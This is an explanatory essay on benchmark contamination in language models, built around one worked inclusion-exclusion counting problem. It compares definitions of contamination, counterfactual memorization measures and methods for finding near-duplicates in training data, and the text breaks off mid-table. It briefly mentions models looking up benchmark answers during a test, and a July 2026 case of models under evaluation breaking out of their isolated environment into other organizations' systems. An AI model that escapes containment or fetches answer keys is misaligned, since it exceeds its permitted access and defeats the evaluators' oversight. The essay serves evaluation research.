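# Contamination and legitimate learning when training problems closely resemble test problems

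## The problem, shown on one counting question and its relatives

Benchmark contamination is the leakage of test problems, or of information about them, into a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers used to score models, and a leak makes the score overstate the ability that the benchmark should measure. Almost everyone agrees that a copy of the test in the training data is contamination. Opinions differ on training problems that closely resemble the test problems without being copies, such as a reworded version or the same question with other numbers. A model trained on those may have learned how to solve problems of that sort, or it may have learned something much narrower that happens to fit the test, and its answers can look the same either way.

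### Why a score cannot separate recall from skill

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, by repeatedly adjusting the program's internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further on smaller collections, such as sample conversations, worked problems and exercises whose answers a computer can check. All of this material, called the training data, is far too large for anyone to read, so exam papers, homework forums and solution write-ups go in along with recipes and news.

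Scoring is simple by comparison. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on recent mathematics competitions. Models put their final answer in a marked box, a program checks whether it equals the official one, and the score is the average over four attempts at each problem. Proofs need human graders, but most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so how a model reached it does not affect the score.

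Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. One model remembers the answers to 40 of them from its training data and can work out half of the other 60, so it scores 70. A second model remembers none and can work out 70, so it also scores 70. On 100 fresh problems of the same difficulty the first would get about 50 and the second about 70. In general, if a model recalls a share r of the answers and can solve a share s of the rest, then

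score = r + (1 − r) × s

which is one equation with two unknowns. Real models are messier than this (they can half-remember a solution and work out the remainder), but the mess only makes the two harder to pull apart. Finding r takes evidence from somewhere other than the score.

The usual remedy is decontamination, in which developers remove training items that match benchmark items before training. The aim is a benchmark made up of held-out items, which are test problems that did not enter the training under study as copies or deliberate duplicates. Many filters compare strings of text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, looks for overlaps of 13 consecutive words.

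Excluding a benchmark's own web page from training data is easy, but excluding related material is harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that keep a problem's structure, as well as training sets of questions and answers written in the style of a benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy even new benchmarks into other repositories and discussion forums.

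### One test problem and six possible training items

Take this as the test problem:

*How many integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5?*

The number of multiples of n up to 1000 is 1000 divided by n, rounded down. That gives 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, for a sum of 533. This sum counts each of the 66 multiples of 15 twice, but the question excludes them, so the solver subtracts 66 twice: 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401.

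The method behind this is inclusion-exclusion, which counts overlapping sets by adding their sizes and then correcting for members counted too often. The USAMO Guide's *inclusion exclusion* page, written for olympiad mathematics students, gives the "exactly one" case as |A| + |B| − 2|A∩B|, where the bars mean the number of members and A∩B is the overlap.

Now suppose the problem belongs to a benchmark, and that the model's training data contained one of the following.

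1. A verbatim copy of the question, with its answer, 401.
2. A paraphrase with its answer ("Among the first thousand positive whole numbers, how many are multiples of 3 or of 5 but not of both?"), or a translation into another language.
3. The same question with 4 and 7 in place of 3 and 5. The solution runs 250 + 142 − 2 × 35 = 322.
4. The same question with 6 and 10. The overlap now consists of the multiples of 30, because 30 is the least common multiple of 6 and 10 (the smallest number that both of them divide). The solution runs 166 + 100 − 2 × 33 = 200.
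5. A different problem that yields to inclusion-exclusion. The USAMO Guide has one about a school where 80 students play chess, 60 play Go and 50 play Scrabble, with some playing two or all three; the reader has to find how many play at least one game, and the answer is 135.
6. A text on divisibility that explains factors and multiples but never counts overlapping sets.

The version with 4 and 7 and the version with 6 and 10 share a template with the test problem. A template is the structure that remains when blanks replace a problem's names and numbers: "How many integers from 1 to __ are divisible by exactly one of __ and __?" A technique is a solution method that works across many templates. Inclusion-exclusion, for example, works for problems about divisors and problems about chess players. "Near-duplicate" covers paraphrases, translations and versions that share a template (items 2,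 3 and 4).

All six are realistic. On GMAT Club, a forum for people preparing for a business-school entrance exam, a tutor with the username Bunuel explains how many positive integers below 200 are multiples of 12 or of 13 but not of both (15 + 16 − 2 = 29). This problem follows the test problem's template but is worded differently. The mathematics site NRICH's *Inclusion Exclusion* page includes the problem of counting the integers between 1 and 1200 that are multiples of none of 2, 3 and 5. A set of programming-course slides, *inclusion exclusion*, quotes the first problem on the puzzle site Project Euler, which is to find the sum of all multiples of 3 or 5 below 1000. It has the same divisors as the test problem and nearly the same range, but the answer is a sum instead of a count, and multiples of 15 are included. It would fall somewhere between items 3 and 5, and plenty of real training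 text falls in such gaps.

### What people agree on, and what they dispute

Nearly everyone considers the verbatim copy to be contamination. A model that has memorized it can output 401 without counting anything, so its success is no evidence of how it would do on any other problem.

Nearly everyone counts training on the chess problem as legitimate learning. To use it to solve the test problem, a model has to treat divisibility as membership of a set, work out which numbers are in the overlap, and change the correction from "at least one" to "exactly one". Banning such training items would make it impossible to teach the model mathematics at all. The text on divisibility raises even fewer objections, though it may well supply a fact that the solution needs.

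The paraphrase is disputed mainly because it passes as new text. I see little else in its favour as a training item, because it includes the answer and the model only has to recognise that the two questions mean the same thing.

Spiesberger and colleagues call training on such reworded items "soft contamination", and string filters mostly miss them. In the counting example, the test problem and the 4-and-7 problem open with the same 13 words, so a 13-word filter would delete the 4-and-7 problem, which doesn't contain the test answer, and keep the paraphrase, which does.

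The disagreement is real in the case of 4 and 7. The answer 322 is useless on the test, but every line of the solution still works once the solver changes the numbers. Someone who wanted the benchmark to measure whether a model can find a method will object that the training data supplied it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) leans this way, counting as contamination any neighbouring information sufficient to point the model toward the correct answer. Read strictly, that definition might also cover the chess problem, which is a reason to be careful with it.

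The reply is that people learn mathematics from just such exercises. The question came up in February 2025, when researchers were testing models on newly published problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of that year's AIME problems. For Problem 1, they list a question on the public question-and-answer site Quora. Rute (2025) started a thread, *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, on a forum for users of the proof software Lean. Joseph Myers, who had helped select problems for the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, answered that some similarity to known problems is inevitable at this level, and that much of problem solving consists of spotting similarities to ideas seen before. He added that a model that had seen a similar public problem had no unfair advantage over a contestant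 who had seen it too.

That settles whether the model competed fairly, but not what its score predicts. A contestant who recognizes one old problem gains a few points, whereas a model may have trained on thousands of problems that closely resemble those on the test. Someone who wants to use the model on problems unlike any published ones needs to know how well it would score without that help.

### Answer, procedure and technique

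A model can store at least three things after training on solved problems. The first is the answer to a specific question, here 401. The second is a procedure for one template. For the counting template, the procedure might be to divide 1000 by each of the two numbers, round each result down and add them, then divide 1000 by the product of the two numbers, round down, and subtract that result twice. The third is a technique, here inclusion-exclusion, along with enough understanding of what an overlap is to set up the calculation on an unfamiliar template.

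All three give 401 on the test problem. They come apart on its relatives:

| Problem | Correct answer | Stored answer only | Procedure that multiplies the divisors | Technique, with the least common multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 401 | 401 | 401 | 401 |
| 4 and 7 | 322 | fails | 322 | 322 |
| 6 and 10 | 200 | fails | 234 | 200 |
| Chess, Go and Scrabble | 135 | fails | does not apply | 135 |

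Testing on 4 and 7 catches only a model that stored an answer. A model that always multiplies the two numbers to find their overlap also passes, because 4 and 7 have no common factor and the numbers divisible by both are exactly the multiples of 4 × 7 = 28. The same goes for 3 and 5. But 6 and 10 have the factor 2 in common, so the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 30. The model counts the 16 multiples of 60 instead of the 33 multiples of 30 and answers 166 + 100 − 2 × 16 = 234. Its rule was already wrong when it gave the right answer for 4 and 7.

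A model that multiplies the numbers instead of finding their least common multiple may often be right by luck. The published problem on GMAT Club uses 12 and 13, the one on NRICH uses 2, 3 and 5, and the one on Project Euler uses 3 and 5. Multiplying works for all of them, so a model could train on all three and never see a case where the shortcut fails, though the USAMO Guide does tell readers to use the least common multiple. A training problem with 6 and 10 therefore differs from one with 4 and 7 in more than its numbers, because its correct answer shows that multiplying can fail.

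The 6-and-10 problem has limits as a test, though. A model that answers 234 may understand inclusion-exclusion but lack one fact about divisibility, of the kind item 6 could have supplied. A model that answers 200 may have stored a correct procedure for this one template and still be unable to solve the chess player problem. Distinguishing such a procedure from a general technique requires a problem on another template.

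Human learners show the same confusion. On GMAT Club, several people who had studied the "12 or 13 but not both" problem moved on to counting the integers up to 1000 that are not divisible by 11 or by 35. Bunuel's solution subtracts the overlap once, to get 90 + 28 − 2 = 116 numbers to remove. The learners wanted to know why it didn't subtract the overlap twice, as the earlier solution had. They knew the steps but had not yet connected them to the question.

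*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error by a language model. In the original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sat in consecutive seats, which is 10/120 = 1/12. The altered problem fixes the speaking order and requires the first speaker to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. Only two of the six speaking orders of three people in consecutive seats put the middle person second, so the answer drops to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the altered problem in half of 20 runs, and Huang and colleagues traced 30% of the mistakes to this confusion with the original.

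This is only one problem and one older model, but the same model followed the old pattern in some runs and solved the new problem in others, so asking whether a model as a whole memorizes or reasons is too coarse. A benchmark score combines many such attempts, and some successes may come from recall while others come from general skill. Anyone who cites a score to claim that a model generalizes therefore needs evidence of whether the score came from stored answers, a procedure that fits one template, or a technique.

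## Definitions of the boundary, and the cases on which they disagree

Whether the problem with 4 and 7 contaminates a test question about 3 and 5 depends on the definition of contamination. Researchers have defined it in at least four ways: by how much the two problems resemble each other, by whether learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, by how the model scores on other tests, and by what someone claims the score shows. The four definitions agree on a verbatim copy but disagree on the middle of the list of six training items, which is where most of the material on the web falls.

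### By resemblance

The 13-word filter from GPT-3 is the simplest definition of this kind. More elaborate versions rank training items by their similarity to test items, from exact copies through paraphrases to looser likenesses, and count anything more similar than a chosen threshold as contamination. These definitions are practical because an auditor needs only the two texts and can delete the offending item before training.

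Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, takes this scale a long way. The worry there is synthetic training data, meaning problems and solutions that one language model writes for the training of another. The writing model may have absorbed a benchmark and may imitate it without repeating a phrase. Mehta built four sets of contaminated data to represent the scale:

1. exact benchmark questions;
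2. paraphrases of benchmark questions, written by GPT-4;
3. problems close to the benchmark in concept, such as similar types of mathematics problem, without direct paraphrase;
4. problems whose solutions follow chains of reasoning similar to those in benchmark examples.

The 4-and-7 problem belongs in the third set or an earlier one. The chess problem might belong in the fourth, since its solution also adds the sizes of some sets and corrects for overlap.

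Without some qualification, the fourth set would count teaching a method as contamination. Mehta qualifies it by saying that the detector should flag only similarity "beyond what would be expected from common problem-solving strategies". That is sensible, but the dispute then becomes how much similarity to expect. Any two correct solutions by inclusion-exclusion will resemble each other. To call a resemblance suspicious, an auditor has to know how much of it the technique produces by itself, which already amounts to knowing where the boundary is.

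In practice the detector relies on wording. It extracts the steps of each solution and compares sets of short word sequences to compute a weighted sum of three similarities (in logical structure, in steps and in argument). The solutions for 3 and 5 and for 4 and 7 share nearly every phrase, while the chess solution shares few, so this measure would probably separate a shared template from a shared technique fairly well, though only because the wording differs.

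Mehta reports results as F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector catches most contaminated items and raises few false alarms. The detector's F1 falls from 0.96 on exact copies to 0.875 on paraphrases, 0.755 on conceptual neighbours and 0.65 on shared reasoning. A 13-word filter scores 0.21 on that last set. Three machine-learning researchers supplied the labels that define a correct answer, so for the least literal kinds of resemblance, the scores partly measure agreement with those three people about what counts as contamination.

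*DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a variant v of a test item x as any transformation of x that leaves its core content f unchanged, so that f(v) = f(x), and allows transformations that change the numbers. This definition has the same weakness, since the 4-and-7 problem is a variant if and only if "core content" excludes the numbers.

Resemblance is also a poor guide to how much a training problem affects the test result. The 13-word filter deleted the 4-and-7 problem but kept the paraphrase. A better measure of meaning would fix that case, but it would still rank training problems by how similar they are to the test problem, and what matters is how much of the test problem they leave for the model to work out.

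### By whether learning one problem is enough for the other

Spiesberger and colleagues define an exact duplicate as a training item that contains the test item verbatim, apart from formatting. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that shares the test item's algorithmic core or logical structure, so that "learning to solve it suffices to solve the test item", even if the wording, story and names all differ.

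This brings in problems that a scale of resemblance would rank low. Take a programming exercise: given N, a and b, count the integers from 1 to N that are divisible by exactly one of a and b. It looks unlike the test question and asks for more. But whoever can solve it has the formula

count = ⌊N/a⌋ + ⌊N/b⌋ − 2 × ⌊N/lcm(a, b)⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and lcm is the least common multiple. Putting in 1000, 3 and 5 gives 401. Spiesberger and colleagues count more general problems like this one as duplicates on purpose, and note that other definitions leave them out.

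Sufficiency can hold in only one direction. A model that has properly learned the 6-and-10 problem can also solve the 3-and-5 problem, so the 6-and-10 problem is a duplicate of the test question. The reverse may not hold, because a model can learn the 3-and-5 problem by multiplying the divisors and then get the 6-and-10 problem wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to judge pairs of programming problems. They instructed it to count a training problem with more requirements than the test problem as a duplicate if solving it would trivially solve the test problem, but not to count one with fewer requirements.

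A textbook theorem is hard to classify. Suppose the training data contained only the general rule for counting the elements in exactly one of two sets, |A| + |B| − 2|A∩B|. The definition applies to this theorem because its proof is often a textbook exercise. A student who can prove it still has to treat the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5 as the two sets, count each by division, and find that the overlap consists of the multiples of 15. Strictly, then, learning the proof is not enough to solve the test problem, so the theorem is not a duplicate.

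A capable model may find all of those steps trivial, though. If it lacked only the theorem, learning the theorem did suffice. A weak model might learn nothing from the 4-and-7 problem except the number 322, which does not help with 3 and 5. Whether something "suffices" therefore depends on the learner's background, which the definition does not specify. "Learning to solve" is also ambiguous, since it could mean storing an answer, a procedure or a technique.

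For problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, the instructions told the judge to consider whether seeing the training problem could help with the test problem. A "shared key insight or trick" was grounds for relating the two, but a common technique alone was not. The instructions give the example of dynamic programming, which builds an answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem. A second judge then asked whether the training problem supplied a significant insight needed for a major part of the test problem. This is a lower bar than requiring the training problem to be enough to solve the test problem, because help with a major part may leave the rest unsolved. Yet when the researchers labelled a sample by hand to check the judge, they classed pairs that shared only a technique or an insight as "related", which did not count as duplicates.

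The theorem falls under the definition if inclusion-exclusion is a key insight, but not if it is a common technique. Which one it is depends on experience, since someone who has used it a hundred times will see a common technique where someone meeting it for the first time will see the entire insight. The strict wording gives the more defensible result, as it includes the general programming exercise and excludes the theorem. The looser wording comes closer to the much broader definition in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*.

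### By the model's scores on other tests

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as "artificially inflated, non-generalizing performance", whatever produced it, and so does not classify training items. There are good reasons for this. People worry about leaks because leaks make scores poor predictors of performance elsewhere, so the definition may as well refer to the poor prediction. Training data from the whole internet contains samples of almost every task, so there is no clear threshold above which the amount counts as contamination. A developer can also inflate a score without training on the benchmark, by building many versions of a model and releasing whichever scores best. Outsiders usually cannot see the training data, so they cannot classify its items.

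Their test compares a model's score on the benchmark, D, with its score on a similar reference benchmark, R. A plain subtraction would mislead, because R may simply be harder. Dekoninck and colleagues correct for difficulty with a set of other models. They find where the model under test ranks among these on R, then look up which score belongs to the same rank on D. In symbols, if F_D(s) is the share of reference models that score s or lower on D, and F_R(s) the same for R, the expected score on D for a model that scores s on R is

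H(s) = F_D⁻¹(F_R(s))

A model M with scores S_D(M) and S_R(M) is δ-contaminated if

S_D(M) − H(S_R(M)) > δ

where δ is a margin that the tester picks. In the paper's illustration a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark. Models at that rank get about 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%, an excess of 35 percentage points. To judge whether such an excess could be luck, the method repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of both the questions and the reference models. Here the resulting p-value is 0.01%, which means that an uncontaminated model would very rarely show an excess that large.

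The choice of R determines what kind of failure the test can find. If R is a reworded copy of D, an excess means that the model depends on the exact wording. If R consists of fresh problems of the same sort, an excess means that the model learned the particular problems in D rather than how to solve problems of that sort. If R is a different benchmark of the same ability, an excess means that the gain on D does not carry over to R. Dekoninck and colleagues call this last case "by far the least severe type of contamination". Spiesberger and colleagues describe much the same pattern, in which training on duplicates of some test items raises scores on the benchmark's other items but not on related benchmarks, but they classify it as a form of generalization, which they call shallow generalization.

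Dekoninck and colleagues checked the test on 61 usable contaminated models, which they made by training two small models on benchmark questions under varied settings. With fresh problems as the reference, the test caught 98.4% of them, and its estimates of score inflation followed the true values closely (r² = 0.94). With reworded questions as the reference, it caught 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. In a closer look at one benchmark, the models that the rewording test missed had trained on paraphrases or had gone through the questions only once. This limits rewording as a way to expose contamination, since one would expect paraphrases and single exposures in ordinary web data.

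They then tested publicly available models from 2023 and 2024. None of the 20 reference models had trouble with reworded problems. But Mistral-7B scored 39% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, which was about 8 points higher than expected from its results on fresh problems. By the same comparison, Llama 3 70B scored nearly 7 points too high on a set of science questions, and Yi-34B about 6 points too high on two benchmarks. The models are old now, but the results show that some well-regarded systems had moderately inflated scores that a rewording test would have missed.

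Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect a difference in format. GSM8K lets a model write out its working before it answers, while MathQA is multiple choice and requires an immediate answer, and Phi-2's training had emphasized reasoning. If they are right, Phi-2 satisfies the formula even though its score is not artificially high. The verbal definition includes the word "artificially", but the formula has no equivalent condition. It measures an unexplained excess without identifying the cause.

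The correction for difficulty also has a drawback. If every reference model has trained on near-duplicates of D, then H already includes the resulting inflation, and the test measures only any further inflation in the model being tested. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this. They checked each reference model against the others and dropped Mistral-7B, but this check helps only with a few outliers, not with a practice common to the whole industry. And because the definition applies to a finished model, a developer can't use it to decide whether to delete the 4-and-7 problem before training.

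### By the claim that the score supports

The 4-and-7 problem might be fine for one purpose and contaminating for another. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) make this a principle in *Benchmark Contamination*, arguing that earlier exposure contaminates only when it lets the model reach the score "by a route other than the capability claimed".

One would expect a model to learn to count integers under two divisibility conditions by practising on problems with 4 and 7. The same practice undermines a claim that the model can find a method for an unfamiliar kind of counting problem, because it taught the model the method.

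Angulo and colleagues sort the possible routes into five types by what the leaked information is about, and pair each type with its remedy.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | A copy, paraphrase or translation in the training data | Keeping the test private; removing its items from training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | A private genetics test built from published case reports | Tracking sources; items that combine several sources |
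| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | A question about predicting which gene causes a disease, after researchers found it | Questions still unresolved when the training data ends |
| Distributional | The pattern that the item follows | A new word problem on a familiar template | Altering problems without changing the ability tested; generating new ones |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A model with web access finds the benchmark and its answers | Isolating the test environment; reading the records of the run |

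The remedy for each type does not prevent the type listed after it. Keeping a test private prevents training on copies of it, but not on the case reports it was based on. Tracking sources does not help if the answer became public later. A new question can still follow an old template. Controlling the training data does not stop a model from looking up the answer during the test. In an extreme example from July 2026, models under evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into other organizations' systems, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

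The dispute about templates falls under the distributional type, for which Angulo and colleagues set a procedure rather than a threshold. Before scoring, whoever reports the score chooses a family of changes to the problems that preserve the ability being tested, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant extra clause. They then report the scores on the original and altered problems, each with its margin of error. A difference larger than chance would explain is evidence of distributional contamination, though not proof, and a difference within chance is no evidence of it.

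Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original problems. If it solves 77 of 100 altered ones, chance could easily explain the gap. If it solves only 55, chance is a poor explanation, and a reader should doubt that the original score reflects the claimed ability.

How well the procedure works depends on which changes the reporter makes. On the counting template, a reporter who replaces 3 and 5 with 4 and 7, then 5 and 11, then 8 and 9 will see no drop in the score of a model that always multiplies the divisors, because none of those pairs has a common factor. Adding 6 and 10 would expose the shortcut. But someone could object that 6 and 10 also test knowledge of least common multiples, so the change does not preserve the ability being tested. The reporter, who is often the model's developer, decides whether it does.

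The boundary between the direct and derivative types is also problematic. Angulo and colleagues draw it by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. This criterion works for a paraphrase made from the benchmark, but not for a question that a tutor on an exam forum wrote independently and that happens to say the same thing, because secrecy would not have stopped the tutor. Two identical training texts can therefore be classified differently because of where they came from, even though they have the same effect on the model. Angulo and colleagues wrote the boundary rules after outside readers had often disagreed when applying the scheme to published documents, and they have not yet tested the rules.

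They concede that the distributional type is close to an older problem, in which a test fails to measure what it should, and that they separate the two only by identifying the training data as the cause. Every definition that covers more than copying runs into the same problem, so I don't think this counts for or against their scheme in particular. Applying such a definition requires stating which ability a score is supposed to show. "Scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark" doesn't name a particular ability, and until someone does, we can't settle whether the 4-and-7 problem counts as contamination.

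### Measuring the effect of a training item by leaving it out

Each of these definitions relies at some point on the causal question of whether the model would have solved the test problem without this training item. One can try to answer it directly by retraining the model without the item and comparing the results.

Comparing results with and without part of the data is an old practice in statistics. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) uses the comparison to define memorization, for programs that learn to assign labels, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. Informally, the program has memorized the label of a training example if it gives that label after training on the full data but would be unlikely to give it after training on the same data without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*,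 carried this over to text. Their measure for a training text x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M(A(S), x) is that model's accuracy on x. E is the average over many choices of S and many training runs. So mem(x) is the average accuracy on x of models trained on data that includes x, minus the average accuracy of models trained on data that doesn't.

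To trace the effect on some other text x′, such as a test problem, one scores the same models on x′ instead:

infl(x → x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x not in S]

Memorization is then the influence of a text on itself, mem(x) = infl(x → x).

Retraining a model once for every omitted text would take far too much computation, and random variation between training runs would hide the effect of a single text. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections of about two million documents, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to estimate the effect of every document in that collection.

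Odd, isolated texts scored high, such as a news item in capital letters (0.65). Two near-identical articles about stock options, which filled one template with different company names and prices, scored about 0.04. Zhang and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate rare details from commonplace phrases, but as a result it barely registers near-duplicates. Among some 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the memorization score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). The models that had not seen a given document had usually seen near-duplicates of it. Templated documents also scored low for influence on other texts, because many similar ones "split the influence".

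Suppose that the training data contains five interchangeable paraphrases of a test problem, and that each model is trained on a random quarter of the data. Of the models that lack one particular paraphrase, 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, still have at least one of the other four. With twenty others the figure is 99.7%, so comparing models with and without that one paraphrase would show almost no difference, because nearly all of them have seen some version of the problem.

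The remedy is to remove a whole group of items, but someone has to choose the group. In a hypothetical case, a model answers the question about 3 and 5 correctly in 90% of its attempts. Its training data contained five paraphrases of the question and many other problems that use inclusion-exclusion.

- Remove one of the five paraphrases and retrain, and accuracy stays at 0.9. The influence of that paraphrase is 0.
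- Remove all five, and accuracy falls to 0.5. Their joint influence is 0.4.
- Remove every problem that uses inclusion-exclusion, the paraphrases included, and accuracy falls to 0.1. The joint influence is 0.8.

All three results describe the same model and the same test question. The first would indicate that the training data is uncontaminated. The second indicates that nearly half of the model's success came from disguised copies of the test. The third could be used to argue that almost all of the model's success came from training on related problems. That is true, as it is of any student who has taken a course in combinatorics.

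Attributing 0.4 of the accuracy to the paraphrases and another 0.4 to the technique depends on the order of removal. If the five paraphrases were enough to keep accuracy at 0.9 without the other problems, removing those other problems first would show no effect. Because the paraphrases and the technique can each substitute for the other, subtraction cannot give a unique division of credit between them.

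Retraining a model without a given group of items is still the best evidence of how those items affected it. A developer can use it to measure how much the paraphrases mattered, but not to decide whether paraphrases are the right group to remove, because that depends on the disputed boundary between contamination and legitimate learning.

A large effect from one item also does not prove that anything improper happened. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* argues that data has a long tail of rare cases, each with too few examples to reveal a pattern, and that a learner may have to memorize them to come close to the best achievable accuracy on new cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends this, arguing that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. The problem involving 6 and 10 could be such an example.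 A model might see this exception once, memorize it, and then combine it correctly with what it knows about overlapping sets. The memorization score would be high even though the model had learned some mathematics.

### The six training items under each definition

The table applies the four definitions to the training items from the counting example. The definition based on scores on other tests applies to finished models rather than single items, so its column shows the expected result if a developer had trained on one item of the given kind for every problem in a large benchmark. In the last column, the "narrow claim" is that the model can do counts of this type, and the "broad claim" is that it can find a method for an unfamiliar counting problem.

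| Training item | Resemblance | Sufficiency | Scores on other tests | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Contamination | Exact duplicate | Excess over fresh problems, and perhaps over reworded ones | Contamination for both claims |
| Paraphrase or translation, with answer | Contamination | Semantic duplicate | Excess over fresh problems, but little or none over reworded ones | Contamination for both, if it derives from the benchmark |
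| 4 and 7 | Contamination if the scale extends to similar problem types | Duplicate, if the model learns the procedure and not just 322 | No excess over the same templates with new numbers; a likely excess over new templates | Acceptable for the narrow claim, contamination for the broad one |
| 6 and 10 | As for 4 and 7 | Duplicate, and it also teaches the case where multiplying fails | As for 4 and 7, but the gain should also survive divisors with a common factor | As for 4 and 7 |
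| Chess, Go and Scrabble | Contamination only if the reasoning is more alike than the technique explains | Not a duplicate, unless a shared insight is enough | Probably no excess, since the gain should carry over to other templates | Acceptable for both, unless the claim is that the model invented inclusion-exclusion |
| Text on divisibility | Not contamination | Not a duplicate | No excess | Acceptable for both |

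## Searching training data for near-duplicates

Researchers have to find a training item before they can judge whether it counts as contamination, and they can't read several trillion words. Searches therefore work in stages. A fast method compares every test problem with the whole collection and discards nearly all of it, and slower methods examine what remains. The slower methods never see what the fast one discards, so what a search can find depends largely on the fast method.

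### From shared words to a judge's verdict

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A program lists the n-grams in a test problem and looks for them in each training document. The question about 3 and 5 has 16 words, so it contains four 13-word runs. The 4-and-7 problem shares the first of these, which is enough to count as a match under GPT-3's rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more tolerant rule, which removes a document if it contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-token runs. If each word counts as one token, the 4-and-7 problem contains 25% of them, so this rule keeps it. The rule also keeps the paraphrase.

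Developers use a second method, MinHash, mainly to remove repeated documents from a collection. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

After conversion to lower case, the 3-and-5 question and the 4-and-7 question each contain 66 runs of eight characters. They share 58 of these runs, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 58 / (66 + 66 − 58), or about 0.78.

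Computing J for every pair of documents would take too long. MinHash turns each run into a number by a fixed scrambling rule and keeps only the smallest number from each text. Every run in the two texts is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the texts keep the same number exactly when that run occurs in both, so the chance of a match is J. Repeating this with 128 different scrambling rules gives each text a list of 128 numbers, and a program can estimate J from the share that match. The two counting questions would match about 100 times. Beam's developers use MinHash only to propose pairs, which they then check by comparing the texts with a slower method.

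Jaccard similarity is a poor way to find a short question in a long page. If a web page has 2,000 different character runs and quotes all 66 runs of the test question, J is only 66/2000, or 0.03. The 30% rule divides by the size of the test item instead, so the same page scores 100%.

Embeddings drop the dependence on wording. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

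cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The paraphrase should land close to the test question, and so should the translation if the model handles both languages. But so should the 4-and-7 problem, and the similarity doesn't tell an auditor which of them contains the test answer. A text on divisibility might even score higher than the chess problem, although only the chess problem teaches inclusion-exclusion.

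For that reason recent searches end with a judge, a language model that reads both texts and answers a question about how they are related. Judging is expensive, so it comes last and covers only the closest candidates. For the six relatives of the test problem, one would expect roughly this:

| Training item | One shared 13-word run | Jaccard of at least 0.8 | Embedding | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
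| Verbatim copy | Caught | Caught alone, missed in a long page | Caught | Caught |
| Paraphrase or translation | Missed | Missed | Usually ranks high | Usually caught |
| 4 and 7 | Caught, unless reworded | Just missed (0.78) | Ranks high | Depends on the question put to the judge |
| 6 and 10 | Caught, unless reworded | Just missed (0.77) | Ranks high | Depends on the question |
| Chess, Go and Scrabble | Missed | Missed | Probably ranks low | At most "related" |
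| Text on divisibility | Missed | Missed | Shares the topic | Unrelated |

One model developer measured the differences in October 2026. It altered a benchmark's tasks in 13 ways, at four strengths, and counted how many altered tasks each method detected when set to raise no false alarms. Word overlap detected 26%, embeddings 61% and the judge 88%. Together, the three methods detected 97% of the paraphrases and 95% of the translations, but only 74% of the versions that another model had rewritten in more general terms. All the variants were derived from the benchmark, so a similar problem that a tutor wrote independently may be harder to detect.

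### What a search of Olmo 3's data found

Olmo 3 is a family of language models whose developers publish the training data, so outsiders can search it. Spiesberger and colleagues took a 1% random sample of the text from the early, largest stage of training. They added all the data from later stages: about 2 million sample prompts with responses, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts exercises and training favours its successful attempts. They report a total of around 260 GB of text.

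They computed the cosine similarity between each test problem and every piece of this text. From each of five collections, they took either the 100 most similar pieces or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each pair, and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the pairs Flash had labelled as duplicates.

The search covered MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners, and a set of 468 contest problems from CodeForces. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its top matches, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. (An appendix gives 77.5% for CodeForces.) One of the pairs looks like this:

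| | Test problem, MBPP number 297 | Training item |
|---|---|---|
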